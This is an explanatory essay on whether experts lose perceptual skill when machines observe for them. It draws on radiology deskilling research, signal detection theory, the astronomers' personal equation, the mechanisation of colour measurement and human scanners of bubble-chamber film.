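# Do experts lose the ability to see for themselves when machines do the observing?

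## What is expert perception, and what does it mean to hand it to a machine?

Expert perception is the trained ability to detect or classify, by looking or listening, what an untrained person would miss. Astronomers, radiologists and pilots depend on it. Instruments have long done part of their observing, and software now marks or interprets much of what the instruments record. People have long asked whether the human ability survives this, and the question has become pressing in medicine since 2025. Berzin's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* describes an observational study from that year suggesting that experienced colonoscopists lost some of their proficiency at finding polyps after working with AI.

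A radiologist looking at a chest X-ray may stop at a faint shadow low in the left lung where a student sees only ribs, a heart and some grey. The radiologist does not have better eyes. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which radiologists were no better than laypeople at finding the character Waldo in crowded picture-book scenes. On medical images, however, radiologists' eyes land on the abnormality sooner and with fewer stops than novices' eyes do, and radiologists can pick up subtle abnormalities in an image shown for a quarter of a second. Researchers still dispute how much that first glimpse contributes, since experts in one experiment found just as many lung nodules without it.

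### How people learn to see a shadow

In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) studied the early stages of this learning in 60 novices with an average age of about 21. At the start, the novices could not tell an X-ray with a lung tumour from one without. They then did 180 trials a day for four days. On each trial they saw two X-rays side by side and clicked on the one they thought was abnormal, and a red frame showed them the right answer. They also clicked where they thought the tumour was, and a smaller frame showed its location.

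After the four days they did slightly better than chance on X-rays they had not trained on. They called 66% of the most obvious tumours cancer, and 41% of the faintest. They also called 41% of the healthy images cancer, so the training had no measurable effect on their ability to detect the faintest tumours.

The same experiments suggest what the novices had learned. They did poorly when they saw only a tight square containing the tumour. When the square was twice as wide and included some of the surrounding tissue, they did better than before training, even on new images (only 12 people took this test). So they seem to have learned to use the contrast between a spot and what lies around it. They could also pick out the abnormal images from their training set with the tumour cut out, probably from incidental details such as a slightly darker rib cage. This didn't help them with new images.

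Some perceptual skills take much less training. Sha and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment on pelvic fractures, where the best five novices reached about 90% accuracy, roughly the level of certified radiologists, after several hundred trials. Learning to spot faint lung tumours, at the other end of the range, takes years.

*Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* reports that radiology residents, the doctors in specialist training, typically learn to read X-rays by rules, and that their teachers rarely group many examples of one problem together or give the correct answer at once. Rules cannot teach everything, because people make many visual distinctions that they cannot put into words. Waite and colleagues ask, "How do you teach to see a nodule?" and report that training programmes mostly rely on a long apprenticeship.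 In *The Tacit-Explicit Connection*, Jha repeats the philosopher Michael Polanyi's story about a psychiatrist whose students had watched a patient have a seizure and could not agree on what kind it was. The psychiatrist told them that it was a true epileptic seizure, that he could not tell them how to recognise one, and that they would learn to with more experience.

This kind of skill lasts as long as people keep practising it and finding out when they were wrong. It cannot be written down in a manual and recovered later, so it matters whether people or machines do the observing.

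Years of experience are a poor measure of expert perception. Waite and colleagues cite a study in which a first-year resident found more lung nodules than a specialist in chest radiology, and they attribute expertise more to deliberate practice with detailed and immediate feedback than to time on the job. On a test that all Dutch radiology residents take twice a year, scores for interpreting images rise by about 17 percentage points in the first year of training, and the gain then halves every year. Experts are also not especially reliable, which is a good reason to want help from a machine. Radiologists err on about a third of images that contain an abnormality, judged against the consensus of other experts, and Waite and colleagues find no improvement in that figure over seven decades.

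### The vocabulary of handing over

Psychologists use the neutral term "cognitive offloading" for getting such help. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as any physical action that changes a task so that it demands less mental work, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. People can offload work to a note, an instrument or an AI system. Doing so is often sensible. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, point out that handing over rote work frees a learner's working memory for harder things. They worry when the work handed over is itself complex, such as clinical reasoning, and they name four things that may then go wrong.

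Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. A pathologist shows this bias when they suspect cancer on a slide but sign it off as clear because the software found nothing.

Deskilling is the lasting loss of a skill after a machine has taken over its exercise. The usual explanation is disuse. In the accounts that *Ontological deskilling* summarises, clinicians who delegate a task lose chances to repeat it and be corrected, and their perception becomes less robust. Some authors use the word more loosely. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* defines it only as clinicians having fewer opportunities to exercise a skill. Deskilling in this sense begins as soon as software takes over the task, and no test of the clinicians' skill is needed to establish it. Further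 evidence is needed to show that the skill itself has weakened.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. A resident who has never read images unaided has not yet built the skill that a radiologist could lose by no longer reading them unaided.

Mis-skilling means learning a machine's errors as if they were correct. If a program regularly marks the crossing of two blood vessels as a nodule, a trainee who trusts its marks may come to see nodules wherever vessels cross. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, describe the result as a flawed competence that passes for real learning, which makes it hard for the trainee to notice. The novices who had memorised rib cages also seemed to have learned until they were shown new images. Trainees are the obvious candidates, but *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* argues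 that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, whenever a clinician absorbs wrong output without checking it.

Most of this vocabulary comes from medicine, and AI researchers rarely use it. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss papers that describe deskilling in other words, but they counted roughly 2,000 papers on AI safety in 2025 alone.

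### Four degrees of delegation

"Letting a machine observe" can describe very different arrangements. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* places clinical tasks on a spectrum from human practice, through machine assistance, to full automation. Arrangements also differ in which part of perception the machine takes over. Waite and colleagues divide a radiologist's work into detection (noticing that something deserves attention), recognition (judging that it is a sign of disease), discrimination (identifying the type of lesion) and diagnosis.

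A telescope extends the senses by delivering more light and a larger image, but the astronomer still has to notice the faint companion of a bright star and decide what it is. They may even need a new skill, since things look unfamiliar through an instrument.

A photograph records an event, so the observer no longer has to catch it as it happens, draw it, or remember it. The human still does all the interpretation, but can now look twice and ask a colleague. Recording can also make expert perception easier to acquire. The training that Sha and colleagues devised, for example, depended on a database of X-rays with the tumour's position recorded for each one. Radiology exists because a machine both extends the senses and records, so the radiologist's perceptual skill is itself a product of delegating observation to machines.

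Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious places in an image for a human reader, which affects how the reader looks at it. The extent of the effect depends on why readers miss lesions. Waite and colleagues explain that eye-tracking studies sort missed lesions into those the reader never looked at, those the reader looked at too briefly to recognise (under a threshold of half a second to a second, depending on the type of image), and those the reader inspected properly and dismissed. A mark can draw the reader's eye to a lesion it would have skipped or passed over too fast, but it cannot establish whether the lesion matters. Readers therefore still regularly use recognition and the later steps. In principle, they also still use detection wherever the software has left no mark, though they may not actually keep searching those areas.

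When an AI system interprets an image and writes a report with the findings and a likely diagnosis, the human's remaining job is to check the report. Checking a positive finding may be a smaller job than reading the image, because if the report places a nodule in the left lower lung, the reader can look there and judge. But to properly check a report that finds nothing abnormal, the reader must search the whole image, which is the original task. A conscientious checker therefore still needs nearly all the expert perception that the report was meant to make unnecessary, but has fewer occasions and less reason to practise it.

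Filtering images by machine may also make it harder for novices to learn. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* reports on novices trained with medical images, and links some of their improvement to how well they had learned what normal images look like. If that is right, software that filters out normal cases to save time would also remove images trainees need.

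### Three effects that are easy to confuse

A radiologist who misses a tumour while using AI has not necessarily lost any skill, although people readily call this deskilling. The radiologist may have seen the shadow but deferred to the software, and might have found the tumour with the software off. In that case, the radiologist's judgement is worse while the software is on, and the usual explanation is automation bias. Researchers can detect this effect by comparing how the same readers perform on the same kind of image with wrong advice and with no advice.

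Deskilling means that a person does a task worse with the machine switched off than they did before they began using it. Testing for it requires measuring the same person's unaided performance before the machine arrived and again afterwards. Deskilling and deference to the software can occur separately. A reader may defer to the software all day and lose no skill, or may constantly disagree with it and still lose practice at searching, because the software always searches first. Each can also make the other worse. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a review of AI in pathology, warns that pathologists who leave routine screening to software may lose their eye for subtle cases and therefore their ability to catch the software's errors.

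Someone who never acquired a skill has no earlier score to compare with, so they have to be compared with trainees who learned the same task without the machine. The two groups must have been alike to begin with. A resident who reads poorly with the software off may have learned too little because of it, or may just be a slow learner.

### Better eyes or a different threshold

All these comparisons need a measure of how well someone sees, and the share of tumours found is a bad one. A reader who called every X-ray cancerous would find them all. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of perception research, deals with this by separating two things: sensitivity, which is how well an observer tells signal from noise, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer demands before reporting a signal. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the share of diseased cases found, which is only half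 of what the theory means by it.)

The theory treats each image as giving the observer some amount of evidence for a tumour. Images with tumours give more on average, but healthy lungs vary too, so the two sets overlap. In the simplest version each set forms a bell curve of the same width. The observer reports a tumour whenever the evidence passes a cutoff, and that cutoff is the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

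d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of tumour images in which the observer reports a tumour, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy images in which the observer reports one. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. An observer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7.

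Now suppose that this observer works with detection software for a year, takes the test again with the software off, and scores 63% hits. The drop could come from a stricter criterion or from a loss of discrimination, depending on the false alarms. If they have fallen to 9%, d′ is 0.33 + 1.34, which is still about 1.7. The observer separates tumours from healthy tissue as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them. If false alarms have stayed at 20%, d′ is 0.33 + 0.84, or about 1.2, and the observer has become worse at telling tumours from healthy tissue. In both cases, the observer misses 17 more tumours in every hundred. The remedies differ, though, since a reluctant observer may only need to be told that the threshold is too high. If a study reports hits but not false alarms, its readers cannot tell which change has occurred.

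In a study by Sha and colleagues, novices' d′ on unfamiliar X-rays rose from about zero before training to between roughly 0.7 and 1.0 after it. The measure can also help distinguish information that improves a reader's discrimination from information that only makes them readier to suspect illness. Waite and colleagues cite an analysis of 16 studies in which doctors who knew the patient's history found more disease without raising more false alarms, which means the history had improved their discrimination.

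Even a real fall in d′ does not prove that a skill has been lost. In one study that Waite and colleagues review, radiologists missed more and raised more false alarms after a night shift, which lowers d′, though they had surely not forgotten how to read an X-ray. Expectation also affects how people search, and readers who expected more abnormalities looked at more places and spent longer on each image. Someone used to software that catches most things might well search less hard out of habit, and would score worse unaided for that reason alone. To call the lower score deskilling, a researcher would have to show that it stays low when the observer is rested and has good reason to try.

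## How did instruments displace the trained eye in astronomy and colour measurement?

Astronomers measured how well people observe long before anyone had a theory of it. In 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant at Greenwich, David Kinnebrook, for timing stars about 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne did. Greenwich set its clock by those timings, and longitude estimates depended on the clock.

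### A difference of 0.8 seconds

Timing a star as it crossed the telescope's view took skill. *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) describes the method. The telescope had five vertical wires in its view. The observer read the second hand of a clock, looked into the eyepiece and kept counting the beats by ear. As a star approached a wire, the observer noted how far short of the wire it was at one beat and how far past it at the next, then converted the ratio of the two distances into tenths of a second. The star reached the next wire about 40 seconds later. The observer averaged the five readings, and Maskelyne thought the result could be right to about a tenth of a second.

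Maskelyne supposed that Kinnebrook had fallen into some confused method of his own. But he had only his own timings to judge by, and no independent record shows when the stars crossed the wires. Mollon and Perkins therefore checked how consistent each man was with himself, by calculating how much his timings of the four intervals between the five wires varied. Maskelyne's typical spread in May 1794 was 269 milliseconds. Kinnebrook's was 353 that October and 461 a year later, by which time he was rounding most of his readings instead of estimating tenths. So Kinnebrook was a rather poor observer and was getting worse, whoever was right about the 0.8-second difference between them.

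This may not be why Kinnebrook lost his job. His letters home show that Maskelyne had been pressing him to marry a protégée, a Mrs Wilkinson. He declined in January 1796 and was dismissed within a fortnight. Lund (2023), in *‘A Vitious Way of Observing’*, finds evidence in the same letters of a months-long dispute over the observations, and argues that Maskelyne never understood what it was about.

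The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel did take the problem seriously. In 1819 he still believed that an observer could train himself out of such an error, and he had worked hard to do so. Then he compared himself with colleagues and found that Walbeck timed stars 1.04 seconds later than he did on average, and Argelander 1.22 seconds later, according to letters and reports quoted in *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007). These gaps were larger than Kinnebrook's, and the one with Walbeck was uncertain by only a few hundredths of a second. In 1823 Bessel wrote to a fellow astronomer, Struve, that he himself certainly did not observe correctly, but that neither did two of the other three.

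Astronomers came to call such a difference the personal equation, using "equation" to mean a correction. Like the criterion in signal detection theory, it can differ from other observers' even when the observer is very consistent. Bessel had already drawn a similar distinction, in general terms, between accidental errors, which shrink as the observer becomes more skilful, and constant errors, which have to be found and understood. The size of one is no guide to the size of the other.

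In everyday work the shift did little harm. Another astronomer, Nicolai, pointed out in 1821 that someone who is equally late for every star still gets the intervals between stars right. Two observers only had to avoid relieving each other in the middle of a series. Finding a difference in longitude, however, meant comparing times taken by different people in different places, so the personal equation directly affected the result.

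### Training observers or removing them

Astronomers disagreed about how to correct for differences between observers because they disagreed about what caused them. Canales (2001), in *Exit the frog, enter the human*, contrasts Adolph Hirsch, who ran a small observatory at Neuchâtel that supplied the time to Swiss watchmakers, with Charles Wolf in Paris. Hirsch thought observers differed mainly because their brains did, while Wolf attributed the differences to skill and education. If Wolf was right, better training would reduce the differences, but if Hirsch was right, observers needed different equipment or a correction for each person. Bessel's failure to eliminate his own error through training supports Hirsch's view, but it doesn't refute Wolf's, because nobody had trained Bessel and Walbeck to a common standard.

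The first equipment was an electric key that the observer pressed when the star crossed a wire, while a device called a chronograph marked the moment on moving paper. Greenwich began using a chronograph in 1854, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Airy chronograph*, and the philosopher William Whewell wrote in 1858 that the new method had greatly reduced the personal equation. But the observer still had to react. In 1887 Greenwich measured these reactions with a machine that sent an artificial star across the telescope's field of view. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Drum chronograph* explains that one pen registered when the artificial star crossed the meridian and another registered when the observer pressed the contact. The observatory could therefore check an observer's timing against the true time, which Maskelyne had been unable to do.

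The transit micrometer solved the problem in another way. The observer turned a drive to keep a movable line centred on the star, and the instrument recorded the line's position as it moved. *A Test of a transit micrometer* (1904), a report from the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, explains that a slow observer lets the line drift ahead of the star or behind it before correcting it, which makes the line swing more widely about the star but hardly changes its average position.

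In earlier work with the key, 41 of 59 comparisons between observers showed a difference of more than a tenth of a second. When the Coast and Geodetic Survey used the micrometer, only 4 of 16 comparisons did, and three of those four involved people who had never done such work before. The difference between one pair of observers fell from 0.238 seconds with the key to 0.022 seconds with the micrometer. Beginners made good observations at once, and practice reduced the accidental errors by only about 25%.

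The micrometer made most of a hard-won skill unnecessary. The Survey's figures show that the job had become easier, but they give no evidence that anyone lost the skill, because the Survey tested people using the new instrument and had no reason to send them back to the key afterwards.

### Photographs, and the lines on Mars

Photography slowly took over another of the observer's tasks, which was to catch a passing sight and draw it. John William Draper photographed the Moon in 1840, but Hoel (2016) estimates in *Measuring the Heavens* that astronomers in general took another fifty years to accept photographs as a research tool.

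Solar eclipses showed astronomers what they could gain from photography. Totality lasts a few minutes at most, and an observer who spends them drawing has no time to check the drawing. In 1860 Warren De la Rue, a British amateur, took a camera to northern Spain, where George Airy, by then Astronomer Royal, was observing nearby. The Italian astronomer Angelo Secchi photographed the same eclipse from another part of the country. The red flames at the Moon's edge matched on the two sets of plates, which helped to establish that they belonged to the Sun. Nine years later, at an eclipse in Kentucky, Joseph Winlock's party took eighty photographs, seven of them during totality. According to Hoel, one of the seven showed Winlock that the Sun's faint outer atmosphere reached farthest near the equator and least near the poles. Winlock also built an instrument for measuring photographs of the Sun,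 which let him take measurements at a desk that observers had previously made at the eyepiece.

By the end of the nineteenth century, some astronomers expected observers to become unnecessary. *Images of the sun* (1993), a history of De la Rue's and Airy's work, quotes H. C. Russell, the government astronomer in Sydney, who felt sure in 1894 that in a few years "the observer will be displaced altogether". Herbert Hall Turner, professor of astronomy at Oxford, wrote in 1905 that photographs had exposed the deficiencies of all the other apparatus, "even the observer himself".

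Turner had a point, and slow reactions were not the only problem with human observers. In 1861 James Nasmyth announced that the Sun's surface was made of interlaced shapes like willow leaves. William Dawes, a very experienced observer, disputed this. John Herschel welcomed the claim, partly because it suited his own theory of the Sun.

Mars is the better-known case. Giovanni Schiaparelli in Milan reported a network of long, narrow lines on the planet in 1877, and over the next three decades other practised observers drew them too. Percival Lowell, who founded an observatory in Arizona, mapped hundreds of them and took them for a civilisation's irrigation canals. No such network exists. In 1903 Walter Maunder and J. E. Evans asked Greenwich schoolboys to copy discs with irregular spots and shading but no canals, and many boys sitting at middle distances drew straight lines. The eye seems to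 join up details it can't quite separate. In 1909 Eugène Antoniadi looked at Mars through a much larger telescope near Paris and saw the lines break up into irregular patches.

Bessel knew that something was wrong because he and Walbeck disagreed, but the Mars observers agreed, which made their error much harder to find. Agreement is good evidence only when people reach it independently, and many of these observers had seen Schiaparelli's maps before they looked. They also shared the same human visual system, so even observers working separately might have drawn some of the same lines.

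A camera doesn't join up dots in this way, but early photographs did not end the dispute. Lowell's observatory photographed Mars in 1905, but the images were grainy and only millimetres across. Lowell found canals on them and others found none, so the argument shifted to who could read the photographs.

### How the eye lost its authority over colour

Johnston's *From eye to machine* traces how instruments replaced the eye as the authority on colour between the late nineteenth century and the 1930s, which seems odd given that colour is something people see. The demand came from industry. Competing gas and electric lighting companies wanted to know which of their differently tinted lamps were brighter, and makers of dyes, inks and paper needed to match colours quickly and reliably.

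The eye was bad at comparing the brightness of lamps of different colours. Two people comparing a yellowish lamp with a whiter one will disagree because their eyes respond differently to colour, and neither care nor repetition removes the disagreement. By the First World War it was not unusual for an observer to repeat a measurement several hundred times. To compare the British standard lamp with an electric one, the National Physical Laboratory used all its available technical staff as observers and averaged their results.

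Light-sensitive cells offered an alternative to the eye, though at first they were no better. Johnston calls the superiority of physical detectors in the 1920s a matter of faith, since their readings drifted with temperature and age. Engineers didn't find ways to compensate until the middle of the decade, when the cells became roughly equal to the eye for some purposes. The cells also responded to colours differently from the eye, which astronomers turned to their advantage. In 1919 A. F. and F. A. Lindemann described two kinds of cell, one most sensitive to blue-violet and one to yellow, and proposed measuring a star's colour by comparing their readings.

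Instruments then won favour partly because they could take so many measurements. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Arthur Hardy built a machine that could record a sample's spectrum in as little as 30 seconds and was soon producing up to 3,000 spectra a month. General Electric began selling a version in 1935.

Opponents had two different objections. Otto Lummer and Eugen Brodhun, physicists who had invented the most popular visual instrument for comparing lights, argued in 1899 that the purpose of such measurements was to compare lamps as people see them. A detector that measures something else, however precisely, therefore gives the wrong answer. Physiologists at an American lighting laboratory also held that the eye was indispensable. Psychologists objected later, mostly on a committee of the Optical Society of America, that a perceived colour often has no simple relation to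 the wavelengths of the light. It also depends on the eye and the mind. (The critics had their own interests too. Johnston observes that people declared the eye indispensable only once a machine threatened to replace it.)

The international lighting commission answered the first objection in 1931, at least in practice, by defining a "standard observer", an average colour response based on fewer than two dozen British men. An instrument that reproduced this average could be said to measure colour as people see it, without anyone having to look. The psychologists' objection was never really answered, and the problem it raised caused trouble in factories. A representative of the printing trade complained in 1941 that two papers with the same red, green and blue readings could still look different, and that papers that looked the same could give different readings. Manufacturers responded with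 more specialised instruments for gloss and other properties that were hard to measure.

The instruments won partly by changing the question from whether two sheets of paper looked alike to whether they gave the same numbers, which the eye could not judge. Johnston's history covers who had the authority to settle a match, but contains little about whether anyone's eye for colour got worse. That authority can pass to a machine even if the people it replaces are as skilled as before.

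### The skill of reading what machines record

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison (1992) place such episodes in a longer sequence in *The Image of Objectivity*. They study scientific atlases, the books of standard images from which people in a field learn what a normal liver or a typical spectrum looks like. By their account, atlas makers were proud of their judgement until the early nineteenth century. They chose or composed the specimen that best showed the type, and called the result true to nature. Later in the century, many came to see this judgement as a temptation. They adopted an ideal that Daston and Galison call mechanical objectivity, in which machines record nature without human interpretation and scientists refrain from improving the picture, even to remove a blemish.

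This ideal had a drawback, because an atlas doesn't teach much if its makers refuse to say what is typical. In their later book *Objectivity* (2007), Daston and Galison describe a third ideal, trained judgement, which spread in the twentieth century. The machine still makes the record, but an expert openly interprets it. Two of their examples are a 1941 atlas of brain-wave traces and a 1943 atlas of stellar spectra, whose makers sorted the spectra by eye, comparing each with standard examples.

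If the sequence is right, recording machines removed one skill and created a demand for another. X-rays fit this pattern very well. Daston and Galison remark that everyone in the field had to learn to "read" anew when the first X-ray atlases appeared. Spectra and brain waves also fit. The transit micrometer doesn't, because it replaced a difficult perceptual task with an easy one, and its paper record needed only patient measuring. Hardy's machine falls in between, since its user had to interpret a curve, though a much simpler one than a chest X-ray.

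Whether a new skill develops seems to depend on how much the machine leaves undecided. An image or a trace contains far more than anyone has asked about, so somebody must learn what to look for. When an instrument gives only one number, its design has already determined that. Even when a new skill did develop, the people who had the old one did not necessarily acquire it. In Johnston's account, physicists and engineers took over colour measurement from specialists who thought about it quite differently. The new skill also lasts only as long as people read the output themselves, and later machines began to do that too.

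Other historians' work complicates the sequence, partly because of its timing. Hirsch and Wolf were arguing in the 1860s over whether to mechanise observers or educate them, so some astronomers had confidence in training even at the height of mechanical objectivity. Canales treats mechanisation and education as rival routes to objectivity that astronomers debated at the same time. Daston and Galison could reply that they describe a tendency, and they do say that their categories overlap, but the sequence explains less if the overlap is large.

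Another objection concerns what the machines were for. Daston and Galison open their essay with the French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey, who dreamed of a science communicated through photographs and mechanically drawn curves. Hoel cites Josh Ellenbogen's rereading, in which Marey's photographs generated data in a form that helped him find laws, rather than reproducing what an observer would have seen. Hoel makes a similar case for Winlock, who wanted measurements from his plates and had little interest in "making pictures". On this view, recording machines were attractive partly because they kept the observer's judgement out, and partly because they gave people things to judge that no eye had ever seen. This supports the idea that new skills appeared, but gives a different reason for it.

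### What people still see for themselves

Some astronomers never stopped using their eyes to estimate the brightness of stars that vary. They judge where a star falls between neighbours of known brightness. Osborn (2013), in *Man Versus Machine*, asked whether this was still worth doing when electronic cameras routinely measured brightness to within a few percent. At the time, about 20% of the observations sent to the American Association of Variable Star Observers were visual, and the share was higher for stars that vary slowly.

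For stars that vary quickly, Osborn's answer is no. Visual timings of when a star is brightest or faintest typically have errors many times larger than those of electronic timings. They are also biased, because observers tend to put the moment too late, as Maskelyne accused Kinnebrook of doing, and can be influenced by the time predicted in the tables. For the eclipsing pair of stars BS Vulpeculae, the visual timings since 1980 scatter widely and drift away from the electronic measurements.

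Estimates of brightness can be rough too. Osborn lists the magnitudes observers reported for a comet in 2013 (a larger magnitude means a fainter object). An electronic camera measured 6.8 on 2 May. A day and a half later an observer with binoculars estimated 6.2, which would make the comet about 1.7 times brighter, although it had been fading since March. Different equipment may explain part of the gap. Osborn still thinks the eye is probably the better choice for bright comets, which are spread out and often so low in the sky that computer-operated telescopes can't point at them.

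Osborn lists other uses for visual observing. Observers have followed some stars by eye for a century or more, and continuing to do so keeps the record consistent. A few stars are too bright for ordinary electronic monitoring. People can also estimate brightness from old photographic plates, which record decades that no one can observe again. When Osborn presented this list at a conference, the astronomer Doug Welch objected to much of it. He said that surveys would keep observing the long-followed stars anyway, and that a visual estimate of a comet can be confirmed only against a digital image. But he agreed that visual observers can notice sudden changes in a star quickly and cheaply, with few false alarms.

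These comparisons measure the eye against the camera, but they don't show whether astronomers' eyes have become worse. The only evidence on that question is testimony. *Stars of the screen lose the sparkle of romance* (Watts, 2005) quotes Roger Griffin, a Cambridge astronomer who still found his stars through an eyepiece in a cold, open dome. He said that his colleagues now sat in front of banks of screens and that they "don't know anything about the sky."

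Griffin was in a good position to notice, and he may well have been right. But this is one man's account of other people's ignorance, given in defence of his own way of working, and he did not test anyone. The other astronomers in the article mostly miss the experience of observing. Michael Rowan-Robinson had recently received his observations as data files and emails, which was quicker but "wasn't very exciting". Simon Mitton missed the cool night air and seeing some two thousand stars. Martin Rees, then Astronomer Royal, had never been an observer and thought the large amount of data was well worth the lost immediacy.

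A low score on a simple outdoor test that asked astronomers to find a dozen stars would not show deskilling, because many of them may never have learned to find stars by eye.

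## What became of human skill when machines began to find the patterns?

People still had to work out what the records from cameras and chart recorders showed, a skill Daston and Galison call trained judgement. From the 1950s, scientists tried to give this work to machines too. Particle physicists were among the first, because their cameras took far more pictures than people could look at.

### Searching forty million photographs

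A bubble chamber is a tank of superheated liquid where charged particles leave trails of bubbles. One chamber at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, produced more than 40 million photographs in 12 years, according to CERN's *Bubble chamber photo from 1961*. Very few showed anything the physicists wanted. Hough (1962) estimated in *A Computer Learns To See* that a typical experiment needed about 100,000 exposures to catch a few tens or hundreds of events involving the "strange" particles then under study.

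The people who examined the film were called scanners. Madeleine Znoy, who scanned film at CERN in the 1970s, worked in complete darkness. She used three projectors because three cameras had photographed each event from different angles. She searched for interactions that met the physicists' criteria. When she found one, she wrote down its position as if on a map (A-3, B-4) and recorded details such as how many tracks there were and whether a particle had disintegrated. Scanners also learned to look across the table at a shallow angle, which brought out tracks they had not seen at first, according to CERN Courier.

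The next job was to measure the tracks. A magnetic field bent each particle's path, and the amount of bending gave its momentum, but at high energies a track might deviate from a straight line by only a few bubble widths. In Znoy's early days the scanners recorded everything with pencil and paper. Later the measurements went straight to a computer, which reconstructed the event and either accepted the figures or prompted for more.

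The work strained the eyes, so shifts lasted four hours. Women scanned from seven in the morning until ten at night, and men, often students, worked overnight. Znoy once got through 750 images in a shift, or one every 19 seconds. The physicists assumed she had missed things, but she said everything was correct.

### Scanners as instruments

Creţu's *Human Computers as Instruments* examines how an earlier laboratory regarded such people. From 1939, the physicist Cecil Powell hired women at Bristol to search photographic emulsions for particle tracks under a microscope. A plate of four square centimetres could hold about 1,700 tracks and take 60 hours to search. Powell persuaded his colleagues that he could train young women with no formal knowledge of physics to do this, and they soon learned to tell meson tracks from proton tracks by eye. In 1947 two of them, Marietta Kurz and Irene Roberts,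 were the first to spot the decay of a pion into a muon.

At first the laboratory attached the scanners' names to the plates on which they had made discoveries. As the work became more standardised, the laboratory began to say that scanners "found" events and dropped their names from official publications. Creţu argues that the physicists had come to treat the scanners as part of the apparatus. Creţu calls the distinction between finding and discovering artificial, though it has some basis, since a scanner might see that a track was odd without knowing what particle had made it. Creţu quotes the physicist Patrick Blackett, who held that an observer can detect an unknown kind of event only after learning to recognise all the known ones, which would make the scanners' skill part of the discovery.

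This attitude can harm science as well as the workers. In the 1890s, Antonia Maury's job at Harvard was to classify stars by existing criteria, using photographs of their spectra. She looked at more than her instructions required and noticed that the lines also differed in ways the criteria ignored, such as haziness, so she devised a second scale to record it. Harvard published her system in 1897 but thought it too cumbersome and did not follow it up. The astronomer Dorrit Hoffleit, whom Creţu cites, believes that if Harvard had done so, it could have had a two-dimensional classification 30 years before the one now in use.

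### Should a computer do the scanning?

Luis Alvarez, who built the largest bubble chambers at Berkeley, proposed semiautomatic measuring devices in 1955. His group had the first one, the Franckenstein (named after its designer, Jack Franck), working reliably by 1957. It could follow a track automatically, and Alvarez (1969) recalls in *Recent Developments in Particle Physics* that almost everyone at first thought this feature was a waste of money. A later machine, the Spiral Reader, and its near twin measured 1.25 million events in one year. People still had to find the events, and CERN Courier's *Luis Alvarez* (2012) describes "an army of scanners" at work in his group.

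Alvarez kept them on principle. In the dispute that Galison reconstructs in his book *Image and Logic* (1997), Alvarez held that people have an inborn talent for scanning, better than anything one could build into a computer, and that a good system should use it. Lew Kowarski, who ran data handling at CERN, expected machines to take over the human functions one by one. According to Galison (1992), in *Fortran, physics, and human nature*, each solution to the flood of pictures was also an argument about what it meant to be a physicist, and even a human being. (Alvarez's own eyes were unusually good at this. Stevenson (1993), in *Bubbles 40, The Berkeley Programme*, remembers that he could look at a pair of photographs side by side and see the tracks in depth, while most of his colleagues needed special glasses.)

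Hough wanted the computer to do more. With Brian Powell at CERN he designed a machine that swept a spot of light across the film and measured every bubble, whether or not it belonged to anything interesting. A person at the scanning table roughly measured a few points along the tracks that mattered. The computer drew curves through these points, widened them into "roads", and kept only the bubbles that lay on a road. Hough called this human guidance "in parallel", because the machine no longer had to wait while a person steered it along each track. His group fed the computer all the bubbles mainly because this brought the system a step closer to recognising tracks unaided.

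He had already thought about how a computer might do that. Testing every small patch of a picture for bubbles in a line would have taken hours or days, by the estimate in Hough, in *Machine Analysis of Bubble Chamber Pictures*. He proposed cutting the picture into several hundred small rectangles, in which any track is nearly straight, and turning each bubble into a line on a second diagram. In simplified notation, a straight track consists of bubbles whose horizontal position x and vertical position y satisfy

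x = a + b·y

where a says where the track crosses the middle of the rectangle and b says how much it leans. For each bubble, the machine draws the line h = x − y·v, where h and v are the horizontal and vertical positions on the new diagram. Substituting the first equation into the second gives h = a + y·(b − v). When v equals b, the last term vanishes and h equals a, whatever y is. The lines for all the bubbles on one track therefore cross at a single point, and the position of that point gives the track's place and slope. A hard search for bubbles in a row becomes a search for crossings. Programmers still use a version of this, called the Hough transform, to find lines in images.

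Tracks that lay close together caused trouble because their crossings merged, and the equipment seemed unlikely to detect that there were exactly two. By 1962 a colleague, George Rabinowitz, had a program that linked neighbouring bubbles into pieces of track in about five seconds a photograph. With planned improvements, Hough expected it to process about 1,000 sets of three photographs an hour, while Znoy's record works out at fewer than 200 images an hour. But Hough called the program's work "very imperfect scanning". Nobody had yet tried to make it check whether three tracks met at a point, as human scanners did. He ended his lecture by wondering how people manage it "with ease and so astonishingly well."

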